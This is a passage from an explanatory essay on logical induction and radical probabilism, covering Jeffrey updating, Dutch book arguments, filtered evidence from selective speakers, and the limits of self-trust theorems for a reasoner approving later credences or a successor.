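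If she learns only that the later price will be very close to 50 cents, she has no such advantage and gives S a credence of about 0.5, which satisfies the theorem. Suppose p is 0.49 and the margin is half a cent. The later price will almost certainly be above 49.5 cents, so the indicator is close to 1, and her credence of about 0.5 is above the required 0.49. If p is 0.5, the later price is so close to 50 cents that the indicator is nearly 0, and so are both sides of the formula.

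A similar result covers quantities other than truth values. If the reasoner assumes she will later value a bundle of goods at more than 70 cents, she now expects it to be worth what she expects to value it at later. The threshold is again blurred.

### Changing one's mind without Bayes' theorem

A Bayesian can trust her future credences because they will be her present ones, revised by Bayes' theorem in light of what she learns. A logical inductor can also trust its future prices, but for a different reason, since its price changes don't follow that rule. In a talk on the subject, Demski says that radical probabilism, a philosophy Richard Jeffrey championed, contains "more or less the same insight" as logical induction. *Radical Probabilism*, an essay he expanded from the talk, examines the usual argument for Bayesian updating.

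The argument is another Dutch book. Suppose a woman would pay 80 cents for a ticket on A that refunds her money if B is false, but she plans to lower her credence in A to 0.6 if she learns that B is true. A bookmaker who knows her plan sells her the ticket. If B is true, he buys it back for 60 cents, and she loses 20 cents. To profit if B is false too, he charges her 5 cents for a ticket that pays 10 cents if B is true, a fair price if her credence in B is 0.5. She now loses 15 cents if B is true and 5 cents if it is false.

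The bookmaker has to know in advance that she will lower her credence. If he knows only that she might end up at 0.6 or at 1, he can't tell whether to sell her the ticket now or buy one from her. As *Radical Probabilism* points out, it's no surprise that a bookmaker can take someone's money when he knows something she doesn't. On this view, the argument shows only that people who know how they will revise their credences should revise them in a Bayesian, or nearly Bayesian, way.

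"Nearly so" allows for evidence that leaves some doubt. Suppose a quick test raises the reasoner's credence that N is prime to 0.9. She has credence 0.99 in a claim A if N is prime, and 0.1 if it isn't. If she keeps those two conditional credences fixed, her new credence in A is

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.901.

This is called Jeffrey updating. If the test had made her certain that N was prime, the update would have been an ordinary Bayesian one, and her new credence would have been 0.99.

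Jeffrey also allowed revisions in which the conditional credences change, which the essay calls fluid updates. For example, someone might not know how she would react to a convincing proof that P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false, until she had thought about it. A critic in the essay's dialogue objects that any procedure for revising credences is predictable, so a bookmaker could still exploit a machine that follows one.

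Under logical uncertainty, a reasoner can know exactly which program produces her credences and still be unable to say what they will be next week without running the program for as long as she will have run it by then. A bookmaker with limited computing power is in the same position. He can profit from a change he can foresee, but the "no expected net update" property ensures that, in the long run, he can't foresee which way the price will move on average.

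Radical probabilism still rules out some ways of reasoning, including endlessly changing one's mind, which ordinary Bayesians can do. Suppose a woman is sure that a coin lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, and starts with credence 0.5 in each. The coin is actually fair. Every head doubles the odds that it favours heads, and every tail halves them. Heads and tails will be level infinitely often, and after each such point the next toss takes her credence that it favours heads to 2/3 or 1/3. Her credence never settles, although she would predict the tosses better if she kept it at 0.5.

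The critic replies that she was certain the coin wasn't fair, so she needn't worry about how her method works on a fair one. She could also have considered every possible bias. But suppose she starts by treating all biases as equally likely, and then sees 5 heads, 25 tails, 125 heads, 625 tails and so on. Her estimate of the chance of heads is about 0.86 after the first run, then 0.19, 0.83 and 0.17 after the next three. She could widen her hypotheses again, and somebody could find a new sequence that defeats them. The essay leaves open who would eventually win, but argues that the Bayesian needs suitable hypotheses to be sure of convergence, whereas a logical inductor's price for each sentence converges regardless.

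Demski acknowledges in the essay that little practical guidance follows from the theory. He had hoped for new tools to match it, including a revised information theory and a replacement for Bayesian networks, but had none to offer. A reader also questioned his claim that a radical probabilist trusts her future beliefs only if they come from a process she regards as good. Demski agreed that this doesn't follow from the axioms and said it was how he thought people should interpret them.

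### Evidence that somebody has selected

A reasoner who learns from other people has to consider why they told her one thing and not another. The troll who undermined a Bayesian's credence in the twin prime conjecture never said anything false, but he picked his theorems carefully. The standard advice is to update on the fact that the speaker chose to say X, not just on X. Demski later argued that thinking about filtered evidence is very hard.

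Suppose a listener is certain that a speaker will never say anything that Peano arithmetic can refute, but thinks that the first thing he says could be any sentence it can't refute. Part of the difficulty is that no program can calculate her credences to any desired accuracy. Her credence that he will start with X is zero if Peano arithmetic refutes X and positive otherwise. If a program could calculate these credences, another program could decide whether Peano arithmetic refutes X. It would search for a refutation while calculating the credence more and more accurately, until it found a refutation or established that the credence was above zero. But no program can decide whether Peano arithmetic refutes X for every sentence X.

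The listener has to give up one of these assumptions. The speaker's complexity isn't the problem, because each assumption is compatible with her having a perfect model of him among her hypotheses. Eisenstat's prior drops the certainty, since it checks only the logical connectives. A listener who uses it thinks she might hear that the 87,653rd digit of pi is 3, even if Peano arithmetic can refute that.

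A logical inductor avoids the problem in another way. The probability it assigns to "he will start with X" can be above zero today and fall towards zero as it learns more, so the exact credences exist only in the limit, where no program has to calculate them. This avoids contradiction but doesn't make the inductor a good judge of people's motives. It can learn that a speaker's claims are usually misleading if the deductive process settles a long series of cases, but it has no similar way to learn about a speaker who talks only about questions that nobody will ever settle.

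### From later credences to successors

The self-trust theorem partly solves the cautious machine's problem. Suppose the machine no longer requires proof and presses a button only if its credence that pressing is safe is at least 0.95. In the long run, it expects at least 95 per cent of the buttons its later self is willing to press to be safe, apart from some cases at the threshold. It doesn't have to know in advance which buttons those will be. This guarantee is much weaker than a proof of safety, but Löb's theorem doesn't rule it out.

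The awkward cases can be serious. Suppose an enemy wires each day's button so that pressing it is safe exactly when the machine's credence in its safety that day is below 0.95. By paradox resistance, the credence approaches 0.95, and in the long run it should be just below 0.95 on about 95 per cent of days. The machine presses the button only on the other 5 per cent, when its credence is at least 0.95 and pressing is therefore dangerous. If the machine instead chose its threshold at random each day between 0.94 and 0.96, it would press the button on about half the days, and about 95 per cent of those presses would be safe. The random threshold serves the same purpose as the blurred condition in the theorem. But the machine's designer would have to think of adding it, because the theorem doesn't specify a rule for pressing buttons.

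The theorem also covers only the reasoner's own later prices, as the mathematics defines them. A computer running LIA may print a different number tomorrow if a cosmic ray flips a bit in its memory, and the reasoner has no general assurance about that number. The theorem doesn't make her trust a different logical inductor either. Two inductors could both satisfy the criterion even if one's price for the consistency of Peano arithmetic converged to 90 cents and the other's to 20 cents. In an online discussion of Demski's essay, a participant cited an unpublished theorem that two inductors will eventually trust each other on questions where they get enough feedback. The participant saw no reason for one to defer to the other on questions that nobody can settle, even if the other had been thinking for much longer.

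So a builder can't rely on the theorem to approve a successor with a better algorithm, the kind she would most like to build. She also can't rely on it at any particular date, since the guarantee holds only in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues expected logical inductors to open up research on which reasoners can achieve which kinds of self-trust. They said their own result deserved a full paper but didn't pursue it further.

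A successor also has goals and a way of making decisions, and the theorems about credences don't cover either. It could share all the builder's credences and use them to get something she doesn't want. Even shared goals aren't enough for her to trust its decisions. In the wager on a digit of pi, a reasoner who hasn't yet calculated the digit wants to take the $5 whenever the digit is even, but she expects her later self, having calculated it, to take the $10 every day. She can therefore not want her later self to make the choice, even if she is sure it will know more about the digit.
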